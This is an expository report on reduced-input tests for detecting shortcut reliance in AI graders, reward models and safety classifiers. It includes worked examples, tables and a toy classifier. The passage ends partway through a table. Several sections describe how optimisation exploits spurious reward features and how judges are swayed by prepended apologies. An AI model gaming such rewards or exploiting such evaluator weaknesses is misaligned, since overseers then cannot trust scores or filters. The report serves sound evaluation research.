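# Reduced-input tests for shortcut reliance in AI graders and safety classifiers

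## What shortcuts are and what a reduced-input test does

A reduced-input test deletes, masks or truncates part of a machine-learning model's input and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. Researchers run these tests on models that grade or filter the output of other AI systems, where a correct verdict reached for a poor reason can do considerable damage before anyone notices.

A model that scores solutions to mathematics problems normally receives the problem and a worked solution, and returns a number estimating how likely the solution is to be correct. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted the problem, kept the solution, and found that the scores usually changed little. This is surprising because a solution that ends in "12" is right for some problems and wrong for most, so a model needs the problem to judge whether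 the solution is correct. The scores were presumably based on something else, perhaps how orderly the working looks.

### Shortcuts and cues

Such a substitute is usually called a shortcut, a term taken from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that followed this pattern, but its performance fell to guessing on pictures that didn't. It had learned to use the shapes' positions and ignore their appearance. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original kind of picture, because the moons were smaller, so no test on such pictures could have shown whether the network was using position, shape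 or pixel count.

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the usual data because a cue correlates with the label, and that fails where the correlation breaks. The cue is the feature the rule uses, such as the position of the star or, in text, a particular word, a response's length, or an opening apology. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, instead apply "shortcut" to the attributes themselves, such as verbosity or an agreeable tone. Distinguishing the rule from the cue is useful because a dataset can contain a cue that a given model never learns to use.

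Researchers often call the correlation behind a shortcut "spurious", but they use the word in several senses. In statistics it means non-causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 4% used the word that way. More often, papers objected to correlations because they do not carry over to new data (44%), are irrelevant to the task (36%), are harmful (28%) or are ones a human would not use (18%); a paper could count more than once. Bell and Wang give the example of a classifier that predicted pneumonia from chest X-rays partly by detecting a metal token, which technicians at different hospitals place in slightly different positions. One could object to that model on any of these four grounds. They conclude that spuriousness mostly reflects what the developer or user wanted and is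 rarely a property of the data.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, reaches a similar conclusion more formally. If reviewers like pizza, then both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" correlate with a positive review. Changing "pizza" to "movie" keeps the review positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not. The correlations alone don't show this difference. Using a toy grammar, Eisenstein shows that a word can correlate with a label it has no effect on, and that a word with a real effect can show no correlation, for instance when negated and plain sentences balance out. He concludes that a useful definition of spuriousness requires domain knowledge of the task. A stricter definition does not remove this requirement. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) considers counting a feature as genuine only if it suffices for the label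 in every context, but concedes that this may make all features spurious, since context can modify the effect of nearly any word.

To say that a model uses a shortcut, we have to state what its task requires. For the mathematics grader, Xu and colleagues define the ideal score as the probability that the solution is correct *given the problem*. If the task were to check that each line follows from the one before, the problem would matter less, and a score that didn't change when the problem was removed would be weaker evidence of a shortcut.

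### Graders, safety classifiers and what they receive

A grader is a model that scores or ranks outputs. The most compact kind is the reward model, which developers train to give a prompt and response a number that stands for quality or correctness. In the standard layout that *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes, the two texts go in as one sequence, and a linear layer turns the network's internal representation of the final token into the score. Training often relies on human preferences. Given a prompt $p$, a response $y_w$ that a person chose and a response $y_l$ that the person rejected, the developers adjust the scoring function $f$ so as to raise

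$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid p) = \sigma\big(f(p, y_w) - f(p, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both responses answer the same prompt. Anything that tends to separate chosen responses from rejected ones, length included, therefore helps the model fit the data, whether or not it has anything to do with the prompt.

Reward models for mathematics more often learn from solutions labeled correct or incorrect. An outcome reward model scores the whole solution. A process reward model scores each step, and Xu and colleagues define its target after step $k$ as the probability that the steps so far are correct, given the problem. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) justifies the extra work of scoring each step by noting that a solution can reach the correct answer by an incorrect path.

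A judge is a general language model prompted to assess another model's output. The judge in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), a system for biomedical question answering, receives the question, its type, the passages the system retrieved, every candidate answer and any reference answers. It returns scores for correctness, completeness and faithfulness to the passages, along with an overall score and a short rationale. Judges and reward models are not sharply distinct, since some developers train reward models that write critiques. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, calls these generative reward models.

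Safety classifiers, also called guard models, label prompts, responses or whole exchanges as harmful or harmless. In this report, "evaluators" means both graders and safety classifiers. Which inputs should affect a safety classifier's label depends on its specification. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) bases the label of a response on the response alone. For example, a request for arson techniques is harmful, but a reply that refuses, or that explains how investigators study fires, may be safe. Under that rule, deleting the prompt should not change the verdict on a response, whereas it should change the mathematics grader's verdict.

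### Why a shortcut in an evaluator matters

Developers use reward models to train another model, called the policy, to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as a mixture $\alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is true acceptability and $s$ is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to favor. Training increases the mixture, whether the gain comes from $q$ or $s$. In the paper's small example, training lowers the true rate of acceptable responses even though the reward had looked predictive beforehand. The reward itself does not reveal the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites synthetic experiments in which the reward kept rising after the score from a larger reference model had begun to fall.

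Even a weak correlation between a bias and response quality is enough for selection to amplify the bias. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested a purpose-built policy whose biased responses were only slightly better than its unbiased ones. It applied best-of-N selection, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The share of biased responses rose from 11.0% at N = 1 to 33.2% at N = 16, but did not rise when biased and unbiased responses were about equally good. Removing a known cue may not solve the problem, because, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues, the pressure moves to other features that correlate with quality. In its language-model example, a length penalty shortened the responses, but optimisation shifted elsewhere.

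Shortcuts do more direct harm in a safety classifier used as a filter. If the classifier relies on alarming vocabulary, it blocks harmless requests that contain such words and misses harmful ones that avoid them. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that several guard models flagged harmless prompts more often as the number of suspicious words grew. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), a guard model also learned to treat indirect phrasing itself as the sign of danger, after training on added data in which only the unsafe examples used it.

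### The general form of the test

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ its full input and $r$ a reduction, meaning any operation that takes part of the input away. The test asks whether

$$f(r(x)) = f(x).$$

For the mathematics grader, $x$ is the pair $(p, y)$ of problem and solution, and deleting the problem gives $r(x) = (\varnothing, y)$. In separate tests, Xu and colleagues also removed the first half of the solution's steps, the last half, and everything except the final answer. Each test needs a removal rule that specifies what replaces the removed part: nothing, a mask token, neutral text or sampled text.

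When the input is reduced, a classifier's label either changes or stays the same. A grader's score almost never stays exactly the same, so the tester has to choose what counts as unchanged. Xu and colleagues measured the absolute difference between the two scores. They also checked whether the grader still ranked candidate solutions in the same order and whether its top choice was correct as often. These measures can give different results, because if every score drops by the same amount, the ranking does not change.

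A swap test replaces part of the input with the same part of another example, so that the grader receives a solution paired with a different problem. This tests something different from deletion. Xu and colleagues found that swapping the problem generally changed the scores more than deleting it. The problem therefore does influence these graders when one is present, and saying that they ignore it would overstate the result.

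A part of the input is necessary for a prediction if removing it changes the prediction. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* defines necessity for the true label, by how the label would change if the feature were absent. Reduced-input tests look for parts of the input that are necessary for one but not the other. For example, whether a solution is correct depends on the problem, but the grader's score apparently hardly changes when the problem is removed.

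### Dataset, model and single prediction

The same operation can inform on three different objects, and much confusion comes from running one test and drawing a conclusion about another object.

Researchers study datasets with partial-input baselines, which are models trained or prompted to do a task from only one part of the input. Geirhos and colleagues cite a model that answered questions about a movie without receiving the movie. Such a result shows that the available part of the input predicts the labels, but not whether another model trained on the whole input uses the same regularity.

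To learn about a model, researchers take one that is already trained and reduce its inputs at test time. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) withheld the responses from classifiers that had been trained on prompts together with full responses. Four of the classifiers still reached an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.38 to 0.51, on data where 3.6% of the pairs were harmful and random guessing would score about 0.036. This metric compares the reduced-input verdicts with the true labels, but the equality above concerns how often the classifiers repeat their own earlier verdicts. Studies do not always report both.

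To test a single prediction, the tester gradually removes parts of one input. MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* describes how MIT researchers kept covering up an image until only the smallest piece that still produced a confident classification was left. This piece is a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of input features that alone keeps the model's score above a chosen threshold. Some classifiers stayed confident with 95% of the image missing. The researchers attribute the problem mostly to the datasets, where these odd fragments do predict the labels. Ordinary accuracy tests cannot expose the problem for the same reason.

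### Removing input and adding a cue

Another way to look for shortcuts is to keep the whole input and add something misleading to it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 AI judges pairs containing a response and a copy that opened with an apology and a claim that the chatbot could not respond. The rest of the text was identical, including the harmful content, so the correct safety verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points, Command R favoured the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was nearly even. When the two responses in a pair came from different models, the effect was smaller, shifting win rates by at most 15 points.

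Adding an apology to a response can show that apologies change a judge's verdict, but this kind of test cannot find a cue that nobody thought to add. Deleting the problem from a mathematics grader's input requires no such guess, but it can show only that something in the solution determines the score, not what that something is. Measuring agreement with human labels cannot replace either test. As Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out, if 80% of the safe responses in a dataset contain an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will agree with the human annotators most of the time.

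### The inference behind the test

When a researcher moves from an unchanged verdict to a charge against the model, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The prediction held after the tester removed part of the input.
2. The part that remained does not justify the prediction.
3. So the model used something it should not have used.

Each of the three premises can fail. The first is a measurement, and the second depends on a statement of what the task requires. The third also assumes that the model's behaviour on the shortened input shows how it handled the full one.

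## Sufficient parts of an input and how to find them

Deleting the problem from a mathematics grader's input tests a part that the tester chose in advance. Often the tester doesn't know which part to choose and wants to find a few words of the prompt or response that are enough to produce the verdict. Two search procedures do this. Input reduction deletes unimportant words one at a time for as long as the prediction stays the same. The other searches for sufficient input subsets, such as the image fragments that the MIT researchers found. Researchers developed both between 2018 and 2021 on reading-comprehension networks and image classifiers that are tiny by current standards, so the specific failures they found are outdated. The procedures still work on any model that returns a score, including a reward model or a safety classifier.

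### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, started from a standard way to measure how much a word matters, which is to delete it and see how far the model's confidence falls. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the sentence, $y$ the label the model predicts for it, and $f(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ the probability the model gives that label. If $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}$ is the same sentence without its $i$-th word, that word's importance is

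$$\text{importance}(i) = f(y \mid \mathbf{x}) - f(y \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}).$$ Interpretation methods usually highlight the words with the highest values. Feng and colleagues instead deleted the words with the lowest values, reasoning that the words left at the end ought to be the important ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the model's prediction on the full sentence.
2. Compute the importance of every word that remains.
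3. Delete the word with the lowest importance.
4. If the prediction is the same, go back to step 2. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

The correct answer plays no part in this, so the procedure works on wrong predictions too.

Measuring importance exactly takes one run of the model per word. Feng and colleagues approximated it with a gradient, which estimates how the output changes with a small change in a word's embedding (the vector that represents the word inside the network). The dot product of gradient and embedding estimates every word's importance from a single forward and backward pass. In their experiments, this method led to the same removals as the exact calculation.

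Always deleting the least important word may miss a shorter remnant that a different order of deletions would reach. Feng and colleagues therefore used beam search, trying the deletion of each of the $k$ least important words and keeping several partly reduced sentences at each step. They set $k = 5$ and narrowed the beam to $\max(1, \min(k, L-3))$ as the current length $L$ shrank. Every sentence in the beam still had to produce the original prediction.

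Feng and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by selecting a span of text from a passage. In SNLI, it decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or is neutral. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They shortened only the question or hypothesis and left the passage, premise or image whole. On average, questions were left with 2.3 words in both SQuAD and VQA, and hypotheses with 1.5 words in SNLI. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

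In one SQuAD passage, John Jacob Astor IV gave Tesla money for a lighting system, but Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The network still selected "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In an SNLI example, the premise described a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" shrank to "dancing". The network still predicted a contradiction, with confidence 0.71, although the premise supports "dancing".

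To check whether people could still answer from the reduced inputs, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. They gave the originals to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. Workers also chose between each reduced version and a version of the same length made by deleting words at random.

| Task | Human accuracy, full input (%) | Human accuracy, reduced input (%) | Workers preferring reduced to random (%) |
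|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6 |

The models were right on all of these examples, before and after the reduction. People's accuracy fell sharply on SQuAD, VQA and the entailment pairs, but much less on the contradictions and hardly at all on the neutral pairs. These smaller drops don't fit well with the paper's claim that the reduced examples lack the information to support any label. Default answers may explain part of this, since a worker who sees only "dancing" still has to choose a label.

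In a longer example, the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" came with a passage that gave different practice grounds for the Broncos and the Panthers. The process removed "Broncos" first, after which no reader could tell which team the question meant. The network kept its answer and its confidence. Here, checking the importance of each word in the full question would also have revealed the problem, because "Broncos" had the lowest importance. Feng and colleagues point out that such a check misses cases where the unreasonable behaviour appears only after several deletions.

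They attribute these results mainly to overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a network for high confidence on real examples and never teaches it to lower its confidence on fragments. To correct this, they generated reduced versions $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ of the training examples and fine-tuned the networks to maximise

$$\sum_{(\mathbf{x}, y)} \log f(y \mid \mathbf{x}) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}} \mathbb{H}\big(f(y \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}})\big).$$

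The first term rewards correct answers on full inputs. The second rewards high entropy $\mathbb{H}$ on the fragments, which means spreading probability over many answers, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Accuracy on full inputs barely changed. The average fragment grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on SQuAD, and the Tesla question now stopped at "spend Astor money on ?". The increases on SNLI and VQA were smaller. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened sentences of the same lengths had no such effect, so the effect evidently depends on the particular fragments that the search finds.

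### Sufficient input subsets

Input reduction preserves a label and returns whatever remains when the search stops. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, gave a stricter definition of what the search should find. Let $f$ return a number for an input with $p$ features, such as words or pixels, and let $\tau$ be the threshold at which the model's decision takes effect. For a subset $S$ of the features, $\mathbf{x}_S$ is the input with every other feature masked. Carter and colleagues masked a feature by replacing it with its average value in the data. For an input with $f(\mathbf{x}) \geq \tau$, they look for a collection of subsets $S_1, \dots, S_K$ that have no features in common and meet three conditions:

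1. Each subset is enough by itself: $f(\mathbf{x}_{S_k}) \geq \tau$.
2. Each subset is minimal: no smaller subset $S' \subset S_k$ has $f(\mathbf{x}_{S'}) \geq \tau$.
3. The collection is complete: if $R$ is everything outside the subsets, $f(\mathbf{x}_R) < \tau$.

Checking every subset is infeasible for all but the shortest inputs, because $p$ features have $2^p$ subsets. Carter and colleagues use a greedy method called backward selection. It starts from the full input and repeatedly masks the feature whose removal leaves the highest score, until every feature is masked. It then restores features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the score reaches $\tau$. The restored features form the first sufficient subset. The algorithm masks them permanently and repeats the search on the remaining features, until those together score below $\tau$.

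The search continues until the input is blank because the score can fall below the threshold and recover as more features are removed. Stopping at the first drop, as input reduction does when the label changes, can leave more features than necessary. The greedy search still doesn't fully guarantee the second condition. Removing any single feature from the subset lowers the score below $\tau$, but removing two or more together might leave a smaller subset that still meets the threshold.

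Carter and colleagues also exclude default decisions. If the completely masked input already reaches the threshold, the algorithm returns no subset, since no feature of this input accounts for the verdict. A similar check would help with the Tesla question. If the network selects "Colorado Springs experiments" even without a question, "did" contributes nothing and the passage alone determines the answer. A tester of graders has the same reason to record the score of a blank response before interpreting a short remnant.

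Carter and colleagues tested the method on networks that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA, and compared the results with binding patterns that biologists had catalogued independently. Across 422 datasets, the sufficient subsets matched the known patterns more closely than the parts that competing methods selected.

Their study of beer reviews is more relevant to testing graders. Carter and colleagues compared two networks that predicted, with similar accuracy, how highly a reviewer had rated a beer's aroma. They grouped the sufficient subsets from many reviews. Phrases such as "delicious" and "very nice", which express approval of a beer in general, were often enough for one network's prediction. The other network more often needed combinations such as "complex aroma". The comparison revealed a difference that accuracy had not, and nobody had to guess the cue beforehand.

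A reward model has no natural threshold, but the definition also covers comparisons. A tester can let $f$ be the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score, and set $\tau = 0$. A sufficient subset is then a small part of the preferred response that still scores higher than the whole rejected response.

### A toy safety classifier

Suppose a safety classifier computes the following logit, in which each word counts as 1 if the prompt contains it and 0 otherwise:

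$$-2 + 4.5\,\text{kill} + 0.5\,\text{how} - 1\,\text{Python} - 1.5\,\text{process}.$$

Applying $\sigma$ to the logit gives the score, and the classifier flags a prompt as harmful when its score reaches $\tau = 0.6$. The programming question "how do I kill a Python process" has a logit of 0.5 and a score of 0.62, so the classifier wrongly flags it. Backward selection, with deletion as the removal rule, proceeds as follows.

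| Deleted at this step | What remains | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | how do I kill a Python process | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| process | how do I kill a Python | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Python | how do I kill a | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| do, I, a (no weight) | how kill | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| how | kill | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| kill | nothing | −2.0 | 0.12 |

Restoring "kill" to the blank input raises the score to 0.92, which is above the threshold, so that word alone is the sufficient subset. The other words together have a logit of −4 and a score of 0.02, so the collection contains no second subset.

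The classifier is more confident about "kill" than about the full question. That increase isn't an error in itself, because "Python process" makes the question harmless and a good classifier would also give a higher harm score without it. After the first deletion, the prompt appears to be about killing a snake. The mistake is in the full question's score, where "Python process" lowers the logit by 2.5 but needed to lower it slightly more.

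The sufficient subset omits those two words. Carter and colleagues prove that for an additive model of this form, no sufficient subset contains a feature that counts against the decision. A tester who saw only "kill" might conclude that the classifier ignores context, when it actually uses context but gives it too little weight. The subset also does not distinguish false alarms from correct ones. If "my" and "neighbour" have no weight, "how do I kill my neighbour" scores 0.95, and the search again ends at "kill".

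### Sufficiency and necessity

If a part of the input is sufficient for the verdict, everything else can be deleted at once without changing it. Deleting just one of the other words can still change the verdict. Deleting only "how" from the toy classifier's full prompt lowers the logit to 0 and the score to 0.5, which is below the threshold, so "how" is necessary for the flag even though it lies outside the only sufficient subset. Carter and colleagues argue that the features responsible for a decision must lie within the collection, because masking the whole collection undoes the decision. The toy case shows that a word outside the collection can also be decisive when the full input is close to the threshold.

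A part can also be sufficient without being necessary. In one beer review, the search found three separate subsets that each produced a positive aroma rating. After finding one subset, the search continues only if the remaining text still reaches the threshold, so the first subset was not necessary. If a response contains both an apology and a polite closing, and a judge rewards each, deleting the apology may change nothing. A tester who deletes one cue at a time could wrongly conclude that the judge relies on neither.

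DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, turned the two properties into measures of degree. They apply to a rationale $r$, meaning the part of the input that is supposed to explain the prediction. If $m(x)_j$ is the probability that a model $m$ gives its predicted class $j$, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j,$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

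Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence the model loses without the rationale, so it corresponds to necessity, and a high value means that the rationale mattered. Sufficiency measures how much confidence the model loses when it receives only the rationale. Here a *low* value means that the rationale is enough, which makes the name easy to misread. The toy classifier gives these values:

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
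|---|---|---|
| kill | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| how | 0.12 | 0.44 |

The value for "kill" is negative because confidence rises after the context is removed. The measures also show that "how" has only a small effect, which the yes-or-no definition of necessity does not capture.

DeYoung and colleagues distinguish a *faithful* rationale, which influenced the prediction, from a *plausible* one, which people find convincing. A rationale can have one property without the other. In the beer reviews, sentences that people had marked as expressing an opinion on the aroma often failed to preserve the network's rating. A remnant that looks like nonsense is therefore no evidence that the search failed, and the model may not have used a remnant that looks sensible. DeYoung and colleagues regard the best measure of faithfulness as an open question.

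Deleting the problem from a mathematics grader's input tests whether the problem is necessary for the grade and whether the solution alone is sufficient. Similarly, a slur in a hate-speech detector's input may be sufficient for the label, necessary for it, or both.

### The cost of the search and the batched gradient version

Backward selection on $p$ features takes $p$ model calls to choose the first feature, $p-1$ to choose the second, and so on, for a total of $p(p+1)/2$. The toy prompt has seven words and needs 28 calls. A 500-word response would need about 125,000 calls for a single subset, and the total grows with the number of subsets. That is practical for a small safety classifier on local hardware but expensive for a large judge billed by the call. Treating whole sentences as features reduces the number of calls to 325 for a response of 25 sentences, but the result no longer identifies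 which words matter.

For images, the number of model calls becomes impractical. An ImageNet photograph at 299 by 299 pixels has 89,401 features, and finding one subset would take about 4 billion calls. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS. It ranks all the pixels from a single gradient instead of testing each one separately, and it masks a block of $k$ pixels at a time.

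Write $M$ for the mask, with 0 for a visible pixel and 1 for a masked one, and $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel. The algorithm starts with every pixel visible and computes

$$\nabla_M f\big(\mathbf{x} \odot (1 - M)\big),$$

which estimates how the model's confidence would respond to masking each pixel slightly more. It masks the $k$ pixels with the highest values, since losing them should raise the confidence or reduce it least, and then recomputes the gradient. Once it has masked the whole image, it restores blocks in reverse order until the confidence reaches $\tau$. This takes about $p/k$ gradient computations. With $k = 100$, Carter and colleagues could process a batch of 32 ImageNet images in one or two minutes.

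The final subset is certain to be sufficient because the algorithm runs the model on it. It may be larger than one found by the exhaustive search, since a gradient describes only small changes and each block can include pixels that the decision doesn't need.

### Overinterpretation in image classifiers

The MIT finding that some image classifiers stay confident with 95% of an image missing comes from the same paper. Its term for the problem is overinterpretation, which occurs when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to a person. The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For every picture, Carter and colleagues ranked the pixels by backward selection, kept the top 5% and set the rest to zero. As a control, they kept a random 5%. They tested networks trained on full pictures, and also trained new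 networks on the reduced ones. These are the results for ResNet18, one of their three network designs:

| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 95.2 |
| Full | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8 |
| Full | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1 |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0 |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3 |

The networks trained on full pictures were slightly more confident, on average, when they received only the selected pixels. Four volunteers classified 19% of the reduced pictures correctly with 5% of the pixels and 68% with half of them.

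Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels are genuine statistical patterns of the dataset, because new networks can learn from them and apply them to new pictures. Feng and colleagues instead blamed overconfidence in the model. The retraining experiment is the main evidence Carter and colleagues offer, but it may show less than they claim, because the first network's prediction on the full picture determines which pixels remain. The arrangement of those pixels can therefore pass the prediction on to the second network.

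Figures in the paper's supplement support this. ResNet20, a smaller design, reached 92.5% when trained on full pictures but 94.9% when trained on the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 had selected, although losing most of a picture should not improve a classifier. Conversely, ResNet18 fell to 92.5% on the pixels that ResNet20 had selected. In both cases, the new network roughly matched the accuracy of the network that selected the pixels. The random 5% of pixels cannot leak a prediction in this way, so the 51% accuracy on them is probably a better guide to how much a few pixels reveal about the class.

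Overconfidence also contributes to the result. When Carter and colleagues recalibrated the networks so that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, the average sufficient subset for ResNet18, at a threshold of 0.99, grew only from 2.5% to 3.5% of the picture. For a third design, VGG16, it grew from 2.2% to 8.3%, but only 23 test pictures still reached the threshold, down from 9,048. A threshold of 0.99 can therefore mean very different things for two models, which matters when comparing sufficient subsets across safety classifiers.

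On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed on average 9% of an image to reach 90% confidence, and the sufficient pixels clustered near the borders. In a photograph of a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and in one of a giant panda, they included bamboo. Inception v3 scored 77.2% on full images and 73.9% on the top-ranked 10% of pixels, while a second network, ResNet50, dropped from 76.1% to 45.1%. New Inception v3 networks trained and tested on the selected 10% reached 71.4%. Carter and colleagues say this shows that border pixels suffice for both training and testing, but the retraining used the top-ranked pixels wherever they lay, so it supports the claim about borders only indirectly. A random 10% of the pixels gave 64.5%, perhaps because scattered pixels still show the object coarsely.

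The location of the pixels also depends on the search. On CIFAR-10, the batched gradient version also produced subsets clustered at the edges. The exhaustive version had done so only for ResNet20, and that cluster moved to the centre when the algorithm broke ties at random. Carter and colleagues reply that every subset is sufficient however the search found it. That is correct, but a picture may have many sufficient subsets, and finding one at the border does not show that the network relied on the border when it had the whole picture.

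Sufficient subsets also differ between models. One ResNet18 network classified 94.8% of the pictures correctly using only the pixels selected with that network. Another ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, classified only 25.8% correctly from the same pixels. Feng and colleagues had found more overlap in language, where a second network gave the same prediction on 81.3% of the reduced SNLI hypotheses. A reduced input that exposes a flaw in one reward model may therefore reveal little about the next version, even if the training data stay the same.

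Carter and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, ensembling, averages the outputs of several networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks reached 96.1% accuracy, and its sufficient subsets were larger than those of the individual networks, presumably because a subset has to be sufficient for several networks at once. The second, input dropout, deletes a random 20% of the pixels during both training and testing. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2% to 94.2%, but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on artificially corrupted ones and also produced larger subsets. A larger subset is only an indirect sign that a network has better reasons for its classifications. Carter and colleagues use it because people classified pictures more accurately when they saw more pixels. They recommend both remedies for high-stakes uses but warn that neither replaces better training data.

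### Uses on language models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, applied the idea to language models such as BERT, using code search, code summarisation and duplicate bug report detection as tasks. With 80% of the text masked, BERT kept more than 90% of its performance, which they call overinterpretation. But they trained models on the masked text, so the result mainly reflects how much information the remaining text carries. It is weak evidence about whether a model trained on ordinary text ignores the rest.

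More recent work applies similar searches to larger models. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) defines a *minimal context length*, the smallest number of final tokens from which a language model still predicts the next token correctly and with enough confidence. This is close to a sufficient input subset, except that the prediction must be correct and the remaining tokens must be the last ones in the text. The second restriction means the search needs far less computation, because a text of $n$ tokens has only $n$ such endings.

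Other researchers want shorter prompts because they cost less to process. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) removes the tokens that contribute least according to an attribution score, and reports that most models kept their performance on four language tasks after a 20% cut. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) deletes text from few-shot prompts, which include worked examples of the task. On average, it could delete 65% of the characters without changing the output's propositional content. The figures were 79% and 86% for two models with about 70 billion parameters, and 52% for Llama-3.1-8B. These large cuts are not a sign of a shortcut, because worked examples only illustrate a task and a capable model may need few of them. It would be worrying, though, if a grader's output stayed the same after similar cuts removed the problem or the evidence from its input.

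In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) found the opposite relation to model size in a small study of 60 prompts. Llama-3.1-8B worked with prompts cut to as little as 4% of their original length, or about five words, while the larger Qwen2.5-32B needed at least 17%. Their method asks a language model to rewrite the prompt more briefly, so the result isn't a subset of the original and may contain new words that replace many old ones. They used BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, to judge whether two free-form answers were alike. They concede that it can miss nuances and misjudge paraphrases, so some of the apparent redundancy may come from the measure.

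## What success and failure on partial input show

Input reduction and the search for sufficient subsets start from a trained model, whereas a partial-input baseline starts from the data. As Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe it in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, the researcher picks one part of the input, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the cut examples, and measures its accuracy. Much of the early work used natural language inference, where each input pairs a premise with a hypothesis, as in SNLI. A grader's input also has two parts, so the arguments about how to interpret these results apply to graders too.

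### Hypothesis-only models

Whether the hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction depends on its premise, so a model given only the hypothesis should do no better than always guessing the most common label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, on hypotheses alone. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI, where guessing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it reached 53.9% on familiar genres and 52.3% on unfamiliar ones, compared with about 35% for guessing.

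The cues came from how the datasets were made. Crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and they fell into habits. To contradict a caption about people doing something, they often wrote that the people were sleeping, or that nobody was there. To write a neutral hypothesis they added a reason or a purpose, and to write an entailed one they replaced "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". Length was also a cue, since about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral and about half of those with five or fewer were entailed. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that some of this was encouraged by the instructions, whose worked example turned "Two dogs are running through a field" into "There are animals outdoors".

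At about the same time, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a recurrent network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. It significantly beat the majority baseline on six of them. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 69.0 | 34.3 |
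| MultiNLI (familiar genres) | Crowd workers wrote them | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | Templates filled from another dataset | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | Automatic word substitution | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| DPR | Pronouns replaced by possible referents | 50.0 | 50.0 |

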